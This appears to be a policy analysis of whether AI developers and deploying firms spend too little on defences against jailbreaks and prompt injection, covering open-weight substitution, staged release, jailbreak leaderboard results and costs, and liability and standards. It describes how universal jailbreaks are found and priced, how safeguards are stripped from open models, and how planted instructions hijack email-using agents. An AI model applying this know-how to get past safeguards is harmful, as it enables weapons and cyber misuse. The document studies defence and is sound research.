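An open model also has benefits that a hosted one can't fully match. AISI points out that organisations can run it without sending data to the developer, adapt it to particular tasks, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. Researchers can study its weights, as AISI's model transparency team does. Reliability and access for research both depend on the release being permanent, which also makes a bad release irreversible.

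Open models can also help defenders during an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

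Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has the expertise to start using a new model quickly, while a hospital may need months to install an ordinary software update. Releasing a model openly gives everyone the same tool, but it most helps the attackers and defenders who can adapt fastest.

### Four months of protection

Once an open model can give attackers the same help, a hosted model's safeguard prevents less misuse. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that, on an index combining many tests of ability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

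Suppose a hosted model stays in use for 18 months. While attackers have no substitute, its safeguard prevents $10 million of harm a month, or $180 million over the model's life if no substitute appears. But an open model of equal ability appears after four months, and some of the attackers blocked by the safeguard switch to it.

| Share of attackers who switch | Harm prevented in first 4 months | Harm prevented in next 14 months | Share of the $180m |
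|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40m | $0 | 22% |
| 80% | $40m | $28m | 38% |
| Half | $40m | $70m | 61% |

Some attackers might not switch because they lack the skill or equipment to run a large model. Price is unlikely to stop them. AISI calculated that one long run in a simulated computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost about $46 and $1.19 respectively. Safeguards also barely hindered AISI's tests of the open models. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame the refusals with a few more attempts.

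Four months of protection may still prevent most of the harm if defenders use the time. The UK AI Security Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer". Suppose that without a safeguard, attackers would do $10 million of harm in the first month, and that this would fall by a fifth each month as companies repaired their software. The harm over 18 months would total about $49 million, with $30 million of it in the first four. The safeguard would prevent 60 per cent of the harm even if every attacker switched to the open model as soon as it appeared. But if the developer needed two months after release to make the safeguard work, it would prevent only about $12 million of harm.

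The lag also depends on what people want the model to do. For cyberattacks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the newer version of GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models*, a post that compares public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the lag in general capabilities by almost a factor of two. In the first example, if everyone switched, a seven-month lag would raise the harm prevented from $40 million to $70 million, which would make a $50 million safeguard worth buying.

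An open model that matches a hosted one from several months ago may still be well behind the latest. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Safeguards therefore do the most good on the newest models. Once attackers can switch to an equally capable open model, a developer that wants to protect its reputation could spend more on an older model's safeguards than they are worth to society.

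A defence against prompt injection can stay valuable as long as people use the agent it protects. An open model might help an attacker practise, but it doesn't give the attacker that agent's access to its user's email or bank account.

### Staged access and time to prepare

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before everyone else. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to the model in April 2026 to give cyber defenders more time to strengthen their systems. The early users included Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. ProSight's *Mythos Is a Warning Shot for Bank Cybersecurity* cites a Bloomberg report that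 US officials urged large banks to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

One organisation's repairs can protect many people. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) points out that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and has fixed them, so attackers can no longer use them. But early access may do less to protect specialised software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) supports giving the largest software companies early access, yet expects Mythos to be least able to find flaws in systems such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. Attackers who know one of those fields well might still find the flaws.

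Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models how early access should work alongside liability, the share of the harm that somebody must pay for. A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs those it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. The bank gets the AI model first, which gives it time to remove flaws before an attack can begin. Liability determines how hard the bank works during this preparation window.

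Gans finds that making a bank liable for only part of the harm from a breach can be better than making it liable for all of it. A bank with more to lose repairs more flaws, and an attacker who expects this will hurry to find one before the bank repairs it. In an invented example, full liability makes the bank spend an extra $5 million on repairs, which would prevent $8 million of harm if the attacker did not react. If the attacker hurries, the extra repairs prevent only $3 million of harm, less than they cost.

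The attacker cannot hurry in this way before it has access to the model. The best level of liability therefore never falls as the window gets longer, and full liability is best once the window is long enough. (Gans derives his policy results for a bank that initially has little exposure to attack.) But a long window also delays everyone else's access, and if that delay does enough harm, a shorter window with partial liability may be better.

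Gans finds that the best policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately. A much simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a model will be useful for 12 months, immediate release would cause $80 million of harm that repairs could have prevented, and each month of preparation halves that harm. Some systems may also have flaws that nobody can repair in time.

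| Value of public access | Harm that repairs can't prevent | Net benefit, immediate release | Net benefit, two-month window | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m a month | None | $520m | $480m | Release immediately |
| $12m a month | None | $64m | $100m | Wait two months |
| $12m a month | $120m | −$56m | −$20m | Withhold |

In Gans's model, greater value from public access can justify both a shorter staged-access window and weaker liability. If AI improves the bank's and the attacker's ability to search equally, staged access is the best choice in more cases, but the best window is not necessarily longer.

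The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, argues against keeping such models from the public. He says AI tools have not so far produced a surge in successful attacks, and hopes they will finally give defenders the advantage. If he is right, immediate release may do less harm than the table assumes. In the second row, releasing the model at once would be best if the preventable harm were $20 million instead of $80 million.

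A developer that chooses its own release date may allow too little time for preparation. Suppose the developer in the second row earned the full $12 million a month from public access and bore a fifth of the harm. Waiting one month would lose it $12 million in sales and reduce its share of the harm by only $8 million, so it would release the model immediately. A developer also cannot decide alone how long the window lasts. If a rival publishes an equally capable open model after four months, attackers can use that one, and keeping the original model private for longer achieves little.

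### Who should defend an agent?

The company that releases a model is only one of several that could prevent a prompt injection. Rescorla describes AI agents as systems of separate parties that may not trust one another, where any one party can make the whole system misbehave. Tools come with their own descriptions, so a firm can connect a new one without adapting the model. As a result, the tool's maker and the model's developer may never have tested their products together.

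| Party | What it can do | Why it may wait for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore planted instructions | The deploying firm decides what the agent can access |
| Tool maker | Limit the tool or require confirmation of risky actions | The model decides when to use the tool |
| Deploying firm | Restrict the agent's access and watch its records | It expects the model and tools to be safe already |

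Suppose prompt injections cost a firm that deploys an AI agent $500,000 a year. The maker of the agent's email tool could prevent 80 per cent of that loss, or $400,000, by spending $50,000 a year to require confirmation before the agent writes to a new address. The firm could get the same protection by paying staff $450,000 a year to check the agent's messages. Neither acts, because the firm would spend more than it saved and the tool maker bears none of the loss.

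The firm could pay the tool maker to add the confirmation step, but only if it knew that the tool was the best place to stop the attack. If many firms used the same tool, each might also wait for another to pay.

Because attackers adapt, these companies may have to settle who is responsible repeatedly. When attackers find wording that the model no longer resists, the deploying firm may be the only one that can see the attack in its records, while only the model's developer can retrain a hosted model. The consultancy Mantel Group argues that responsibility for security changes when a firm fine-tunes a model or adds its own data to it, and that firms often assume who is responsible without agreeing on it. Mantel Group offers no measurements, but a firm that has to work out who is responsible during an attack will respond more slowly.

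The way a developer releases a model also affects who must maintain its defences. The developer can update a hosted model itself, but each firm that deploys an open model has to install new versions and add its own filters. A small firm may lack the skill to do this well.

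## Do AI developers in fact underinvest in defences?

AI companies have several reasons to spend too little on defences and a few to spend too much. Proving that a particular developer underinvests would require figures that developers rarely publish.

To judge whether a developer should add $10 million to its safeguards budget, one would have to estimate how much harm the stronger safeguards would prevent once attackers had adapted, how much of that harm would have fallen on outsiders, and how much legitimate work the safeguards would block. If they would prevent $25 million of harm and block $6 million of legitimate work, society would gain $9 million after the cost of the safeguards. A developer that bore only $4 million of the harm would underinvest, because it would keep the $10 million. If the safeguards would prevent only $15 million of harm and block the same amount of work, society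 would lose $1 million, and the developer would be right not to spend the money.

The two cases look the same from outside, because in both the developer declines to spend the money and some attackers get through. The public evidence is therefore indirect, consisting mainly of staff numbers, expert grades and tests of how well models resist attack.

### Spending and staffing figures

In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine AI companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies responded, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, which was "10+". Z.ai's team works on jailbreak prevention and classifiers, so the figure is relevant to these defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams or research areas without saying how many people worked in them.

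In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her rough outside estimate was reportedly about 373 people at four companies, or 3.4 per cent of their staff, with around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI (now SpaceXAI). Many people in safety roles study problems other than defending against attacks, such as whether a model might deceive its developers. Engineers who build filters may also have job titles that don't mention safety, and a headcount leaves out computing and outside testers.

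Olson compares spending on safety roles with the much larger sums that companies spend on making their systems more powerful. That ratio is weak evidence for or against underinvestment. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers added only about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run a model, and a defence that adds so little can be worth buying without taking up much of a budget. A company could also spend a third of its budget on safeguards and still spend too little if misuse of its model would do enough harm.

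Published research is an even weaker guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of companies' published work that concerns safety, but describes the link between that share and the question it is meant to answer as dubious. The measure leaves out a strong classifier that a company installs without writing a paper, and it includes papers on defences that the company never uses.

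The largest sum on record, from OpenAI's answers to the survey, is its non-profit foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI did not say how the money would be split, and none of it has to be spent on safeguards for OpenAI's own models. Anthropic's statement that it doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards is more directly relevant, but the company did not say how many there were before, so the size of the increase is unknown.

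### Expert grades

For its Summer 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using whatever weights they thought right. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas. The scores below use the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

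| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Few of the 37 indicators concern defences against attackers. The two most relevant areas cover bug bounties, outside testing, safety benchmarks and protection against fine-tuning, but one of them, "current harms", also covers privacy, watermarks and military work. The other areas cover topics such as whistleblowing and lobbying. A company could therefore improve its grade without making its model harder to jailbreak.

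The experts graded against absolute standards, so a C means that a company's practices fall well short of what the panel considers adequate. The grades don't show that another dollar spent on defence would prevent more than a dollar of harm. The institute also relies mainly on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency. xAI did not return the survey this time, which may have lowered its grade. Even so, the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which fits Olson's reported count.

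### The AI Security Leaderboard

Direct tests of safeguards provide better evidence. FAR.AI, the research organisation that Adam Gleave runs, tried the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models in June and July 2026. It made the attacks by combining known techniques. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* tests attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. FAR.AI tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and then on the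 full set.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok and nearly half of those on Gemini were universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found none in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

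FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested", but the technical report does not support this. In the report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models.

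For cyberattacks alone, the announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24. This is a simple average, the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. It makes a model look easier to break if many of the jailbreaks are variations on one idea, and it ignores the cost of checking that a jailbreak is reliable. The technical report's appendix therefore gives a stricter estimate:

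cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *N* × *r*

Here *c* is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate attack on 8 requests, and continues to 103 requests for the share *s* that look promising. *N* is the average number of candidates the attacker must try to find one that works, and *r* is a multiplier that rises when the successful attacks resemble one another. With invented figures of 2 cents an attempt, an *s* of 0.1 and one working attack in 100, the cost is $35 if the successes are all different. If they are near-copies with an *r* of 4, it is $140.

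| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The order of the models is the same on both estimates, and FAR.AI found that it did not change under any other variation of the calculation it tried. The order of the domains is less reliable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain on the simple average, but on the stricter estimate it is the most expensive of the four in which Grok failed.

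The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because at that rate 1,000 attacks would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker might therefore need only about 333 attempts on average, and $14,000 is the cost of making them. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 attacks on the same models and all had failed, the limit would have been about ten times as high.

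FAR.AI states several other limits. Its cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing the models' defences but are not market prices. They cover only the price of using the model, not the attacker's time or the risk of having an account closed. In a check against human judgement, the AI systems that graded the answers missed 24 per cent of successful attempts and counted 2 per cent of failed ones as successes. These errors are too small to explain the gap between the models. In the same check, people read 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successes. FAR.AI did not directly test whether the harmful answers were accurate or would have helped anyone build a weapon.

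The leaderboard's most important limit is that FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, partly because of their cost, although it says they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute's repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 suggest that a skilled team may be able to break a model within hours even if it withstood all of FAR.AI's tests. The leaderboard is more useful for identifying models that lack ordinary protection than for measuring how good the best protection is.

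### A choice or a technical limit?

FAR.AI concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, developers have publicly described defences against each class, and competitors already use those defences in their products. Google and SpaceXAI could therefore have used them too.

Other evidence supports the technical half of this argument. The UK institute found that models' general ability explains only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies, who measured ability with a test of scientific knowledge, gives an R² of 0.097, or a correlation of about 0.31. Predicting a model's resistance from its test score would be only about 5 per cent more accurate than guessing the average every time. Developers evidently can't rely on models becoming more resistant to attack as they become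 more capable.

The correlation does not prove that money explains the other nine-tenths of the variation. Davies calls the knowledge test flawed, and he had no figures for each developer's spending. Some of the variation may come from luck or from training methods that developers chose for other reasons. The gap he found within a single model, between hours for biological misuse and minutes for other harms, is more convincing because differences in ability between models can't explain it. Davies attributes the gap to companies' dedicated investment in the biological safeguards.

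SpaceXAI's own models show a similar pattern. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI seems to have been able to fix the jailbreaks in the domain it cared about most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, though the fix may not stop variants of it.

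Better defences than those in common use have existed for some time. AI Frontiers describes a contest in late 2024 in which people attacked 25 models and broke 23. The two unbroken models were prototypes from Gray Swan, a security company, and used a technique that interrupts the model when its internal activity resembles the production of harmful text. Gray Swan also ran the contest, one of its co-founders co-wrote the article, and prototypes don't have to satisfy paying customers. But the result suggests that most developers had not reached a technical limit.

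So the gap between the best- and worst-defended models probably reflects developers' choices. A developer could still be right to leave its model easy to jailbreak if the drawbacks of closing the gap would outweigh the benefits.

### Could weak safeguards be reasonable?

A developer might think the danger is small. All four models resisted FAR.AI's random attacks in biology, where a successful attack could kill the most people, so even the lagging developers seem to put their effort where they expect the worst harm. SpaceXAI and Google may believe that hardly anyone who obtained instructions for a chemical weapon could carry them out. They could sincerely believe this and still be wrong, and they have a financial reason to believe it because they would have to pay for the safeguards. Outsiders could assess the belief more easily if the companies published their reasoning.

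Some developers may also have weaker safeguards because they want to avoid refusing harmless requests. The leaderboard counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every question would come top. Fable 5's early safeguards against cyberattacks blocked a lot of harmless work, and Google or SpaceXAI might have decided that their customers would not tolerate this. That could justify weak safeguards against cyberattacks, but it is a less persuasive reason for weak safeguards against chemical and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic used its second-generation classifiers against such weapons for a month, they refused only one harmless request in 2,000.

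The case that Grok's weak defences add little harm is stronger, because attackers could already get help elsewhere. To write the marking schemes for its tests, FAR.AI had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose safeguards it had bypassed, answer the harmful requests. If those answers were as useful as Grok's, better defences on Grok would have driven many attackers to DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 researchers spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Meta's open model Llama 2. If an attacker could do the same today, for the same price, with a model as useful as Grok, raising the cost of a Grok jailbreak from $58 to $14,000 would raise the attacker's lowest cost only to $200.

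This argument depends on how useful the open model is. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so its results can't show whether Grok or Gemini would have helped attackers more than DeepSeek. A company that advertises its model as better than the free alternatives can't easily claim that the model adds nothing to what attackers already have.

Lagging developers may also be catching up. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic first deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers of defence that July, so a company that started a year later might still be behind even if it was now spending the right amount. But Grok's overall record shows little improvement, since the random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3. Google has even less excuse for being behind, because its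 researchers have done some of the best-known work on prompt injection and it has the money to copy published methods.

### Developers with weaker defences

Whether a developer underinvests depends heavily on the size of the danger, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it would cost a developer $60 million a year to make its safeguards match the best, and that the disaster it fears would cost $10 billion. Ignoring the cost of legitimate work the safeguards would block, they would be worthwhile for society if they reduced the chance of the disaster by at least 0.6 percentage points a year. A developer that bore a fifth of the loss would pay for them only if they reduced the chance by at least 3 points. It would therefore underinvest if the reduction fell between those two figures.

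Open models raise both thresholds. If nine-tenths of the attackers whom the safeguards stopped would succeed with an open model instead, the safeguards would have to block ten times as much misuse to prevent the same harm. Society should then want them only if the reduction would be at least 6 points before counting the attackers who switch. These figures are invented, but they show why a $58 jailbreak does not by itself prove underinvestment.

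Even so, SpaceXAI probably does underinvest. Its model failed against fixed attacks built from known techniques, in four domains where misuse could kill people or do great damage. Competitors had already published defences that add little to the cost of running a model. The company also got poor marks in the expert grades, and Barton-Cooper found that it sent only an automated reply to a report of a universal jailbreak. None of this measures the harm that better safeguards would prevent, but innocent explanations would have to account for several separate signs of neglect.

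The case against Google is weaker. Gemini cost about five times as much to jailbreak as Grok on the simple average, and two to three times as much on the stricter estimate. Google DeepMind also received the same grade as OpenAI for current harms. The gap in jailbreaking costs is still hard to justify for a company with Google's resources, especially for chemical and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI did not test Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers on the leaderboard, and their low grades alone do not show how much a better defence would be worth. Several also release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

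Attackers' ability to adapt is unlikely to be the main reason SpaceXAI or Google underinvests. Anthropic and OpenAI also face attackers who learn, yet their defences withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The attacks that beat Grok and Gemini did not adapt to them. Managers at a lagging company might still think defences are pointless because somebody will eventually break them. If so, they are ignoring the many attackers who would give up before then.

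### Developers with stronger defences

Anthropic and OpenAI have put real effort into some defences. Anthropic moved staff from other work to protect Fable 5, and says that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". It is also setting up a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports. These are Anthropic's own statements, made while it was trying to restore confidence in a suspended product, but a developer with little interest in defence would not have needed to take the steps they describe.

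The timing of the staff transfers has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have rightly increased its effort when a more dangerous model made each safeguard more valuable. Or it may have had too few people until a month before release, which left new staff little time to learn the work. The Amazon researchers' bypass, days after the launch, fits the second explanation slightly better, although any large safeguard system is likely to have some gap.

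Bounties are weaker evidence of high spending than they seem. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new biological jailbreak, which shows that it values one at that much or more. But a hundred such prizes would cost only $3.5 million, so a bounty programme can be excellent value and still be a small part of a defence budget.

A developer can block too many legitimate requests because it has spent too little on defences, even though excessive blocking looks like a sign of overinvestment. Suppose a cheap classifier can stop nearly all dangerous requests only by also blocking $50 million of users' legitimate work, which loses the developer $5 million in sales. A better classifier would stop the same attacks and block a tenth as much legitimate work, but would cost $20 million to build. The developer would keep the cheap one, because the better one would save it only $4.5 million in sales. But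 the better one would also save users $45 million, so society would gain by paying for it.

Fable 5's history is consistent with this. If Anthropic could have made the August update to the model's biology safeguards earlier for a reasonable sum, it had been spending too little on accuracy, and users had harmless requests blocked as a result. But Anthropic might just as well have needed two months of real use to learn which requests were harmless. Either way, a wide safety margin doesn't show that a developer has spent enough.

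The leading developers also defend some domains much better than others. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt that had got ChatGPT to make graphic sexual and violent images also worked on Grok. The finding comes from Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, but Axios reviewed the prompt. OpenAI could be right to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where a single successful attack may do far more damage, but it would still be underinvesting in other defences if they would prevent more harm than they cost. The victims of fake sexual images are often people who never used the product.

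Leading developers seem less willing to accept delay than any other defence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger limits, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A classifier that adds 1 per cent to computing costs has little effect on a company's competitive position, but a pause of several months could ruin it. So if Anthropic and OpenAI underinvest against the most serious misuse, they are more likely to allow too little time for testing and repair than to spend too little on filters. The evidence doesn't show that they underinvest overall, and certainly not that they spend enough to protect outsiders.

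### Firms that deploy AI

Much less is known about the firms that build products on these models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations are adopting policies on responsible AI, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI itself. It also describes uncertainty about whether AI developers or their customers should be accountable. A policy is easy to write, though, so having one is almost no evidence that a firm has limited what its agents can do.

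Companies that sell security products run many of the surveys of security budgets, and they gain from reporting that most firms are unprepared. Respondents may already be interested in the product, and questions about whether a firm is "concerned" or "plans to invest" do not measure spending. Even accurate budget figures can mislead about how well a firm is protected. A firm that gives its agent no access to outside email may need to spend very little on stopping prompt injections, while one that gives its agent broad access may spend a great deal and remain exposed.

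Reports of unrepaired prompt-injection weaknesses would be better evidence of underinvestment if they recorded how serious each weakness was and how long it stayed open. A public list of old reports is not enough, because a firm may have made an attack harmless by restricting the agent's tools without changing how the model responds. Piao and colleagues also found that many companies have no reporting channel. These companies may never hear of some weaknesses, and outsiders can't count how many they leave open.

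Firms' use of defences with few drawbacks would be better evidence of whether they underinvest than budgets or reports. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the DRIFT isolator stopped more than half of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded, without reducing the share of tasks completed. If most firms with agents that read messages from strangers used no such defence, they would probably be underinvesting, unless they had already restricted what the agents could do. A firm would have a better reason not to install CaMeL, because the agent left a lot of work unfinished when using it in the same tests.

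Firms that deploy AI systems and their customers suffer many of the losses from prompt injections. But these firms have less expertise than model developers and often can't tell who should fix a weakness. Underinvestment is therefore plausible, particularly where a hijacked agent could harm people outside the firm. There is too little evidence to say how common underinvestment is, or whether adaptive attackers make it worse.

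## Which policies could raise investment, and how have they worked elsewhere?

Developers may spend too little on defences because third parties bear the harm, because buyers can't judge how secure a product is, or because rivals can copy a new defence for free. A policy that corrects one of these failures may not correct the others, and each policy faces a different difficulty when attackers adapt.

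| Failure | Policy that addresses it | Difficulty when attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the harm falls on outsiders | Make developers liable for it | Courts judge a defence years later, when attacks have changed |
| Buyers and officials can't compare defences | Minimum standards and audits | A model can resist every listed attack and fail against new ones |
| An inventor can't keep the benefit | Payments for defences that work | Somebody has to keep checking that they still work |
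| Research and testing help everyone, including rivals | Public funding | The money may go to a defence that soon fails |

### Liability and insurance

A developer that had to compensate the victims of misuse would count their losses as its own. In the contest example based on Bono's formula, a breach costs the developer 100 and other people 300. The next table shows how much the developer would spend on defence if it expected to pay some or all of that 300.

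| Effectiveness that survives adaptation | Pays nothing to outsiders | Pays 10% of their losses | Pays half | Pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 18 |
| 25% | 12 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 4% | 0 | 7.0 | 29.1 | 50 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liability becomes more useful as attackers adapt, up to a point. Full liability adds 10 to the developer's spending when the defence is intact, but 50 when attackers have destroyed 96 per cent of its effect, because without liability the developer would then spend nothing on defence. Once attackers have destroyed 99 per cent, the developer spends nothing on defence even under full liability. Liability would still compensate victims, and it might lead the developer to leave the dangerous ability out of its product.

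In practice, developers would probably pay much less than the full loss, because victims would struggle to prove what caused it. Someone who loses money to a fraud may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if the victim has a record of the conversation, the developer can argue that its failure made no difference because the criminal would have got the same help from an open-weight model. That may well be true, but if several companies' models could all have given the help, each company can make the same argument about the others, and none may pay.

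A developer also can't pay more than it has. In the earlier example of a $10 billion disaster, safeguards costing $60 million a year were worthwhile for society if they cut the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.6 percentage points. A developer with only $1 billion to lose would need them to cut that chance by 6 points to justify the spending, even if it were liable for the whole loss.

Liability can discourage testing, because a developer that attacks its own model creates a record of weaknesses that a victim's lawyers may later use against it. This effect is stronger under a negligence rule, where the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a known weakness that it left open is good evidence of that. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, so it gains less by staying ignorant. Courts could also presume that a developer was careless if it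 had no recent test results, which would make avoiding tests riskier than running them.

Negligence liability has another weakness when attackers adapt. A court may have to decide in 2029 whether a filter was reasonable in 2026, and a developer that used the same filter as everyone else might escape liability even if that filter was easy to beat. Strict liability avoids this problem but may go too far. In Gans's model, for example, making a bank fully liable can lead attackers to hurry.

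Insurers could reward better defences long before any lawsuit by charging less to firms that resist attack. They could also require tests before selling a policy. If they charged every firm the same, though, insured firms would have less reason to defend themselves than uninsured ones.

Insurers may also find the risk hard to spread. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million to a prompt injection. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever receive more than 20. If all the firms use the same model and one new attack works on all of them, the insurer will receive no claims in most years and 1,000 claims about once a century. The average yearly loss is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve.

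Some insurers have started to leave AI out of their policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A firm without cover bears its own losses, which gives it more reason to prevent them. But it has no insurer checking its defences, and the people harmed may get nothing if it goes bankrupt.

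### Minimum standards and audits

A standard can require better defences without anyone having to prove who caused a particular harm. If it binds every developer, it also removes the fear that spending more on safety will put a company behind its rivals.

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the *AI Security Leaderboard*. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must stop every known or easily discovered version of certain common jailbreaks from reliably getting help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. The standard specifies which attacks a model should resist, but developers choose the defences. FAR.AI says a model that fails lacks protection its competitors already use, though passing does not show that a model is secure.

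Testing a model this way is cheap. Judging by FAR.AI's averages, its 1,000 random attacks cost about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and perhaps $42,000 on the better-defended models, not counting staff time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts. A government could do that quickly, but the requirement would influence only developers that want government business.

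A fixed list of test attacks loses value over time, as a fixed defence does. FAR.AI adapted the jailbreaks it found in public sources because it expected developers to have blocked the exact public versions. If a regulator published its test, developers could block those attacks too, and attackers would use others. FAR.AI's 67 techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, so a developer can't prepare for each combination individually. But version 1.0 of FAR.AI's standard leaves out attacks that learn from the model's replies, and the UK AI Security Institute's breaks of GPT-5.6 showed that resisting the other attacks is not enough. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which will help only if the revisions keep up with attackers.

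A standard based on the cost of breaking a model could keep up with better attacks without being rewritten. Suppose a regulator required that finding a universal jailbreak cost a skilled, adaptive attacker at least $100,000. A model that cost $150,000 to break would pass. If better tools halved that cost to $75,000 within a year, the developer would have to improve the model's defences to keep passing, whereas the unchanged model would still pass a fixed checklist.

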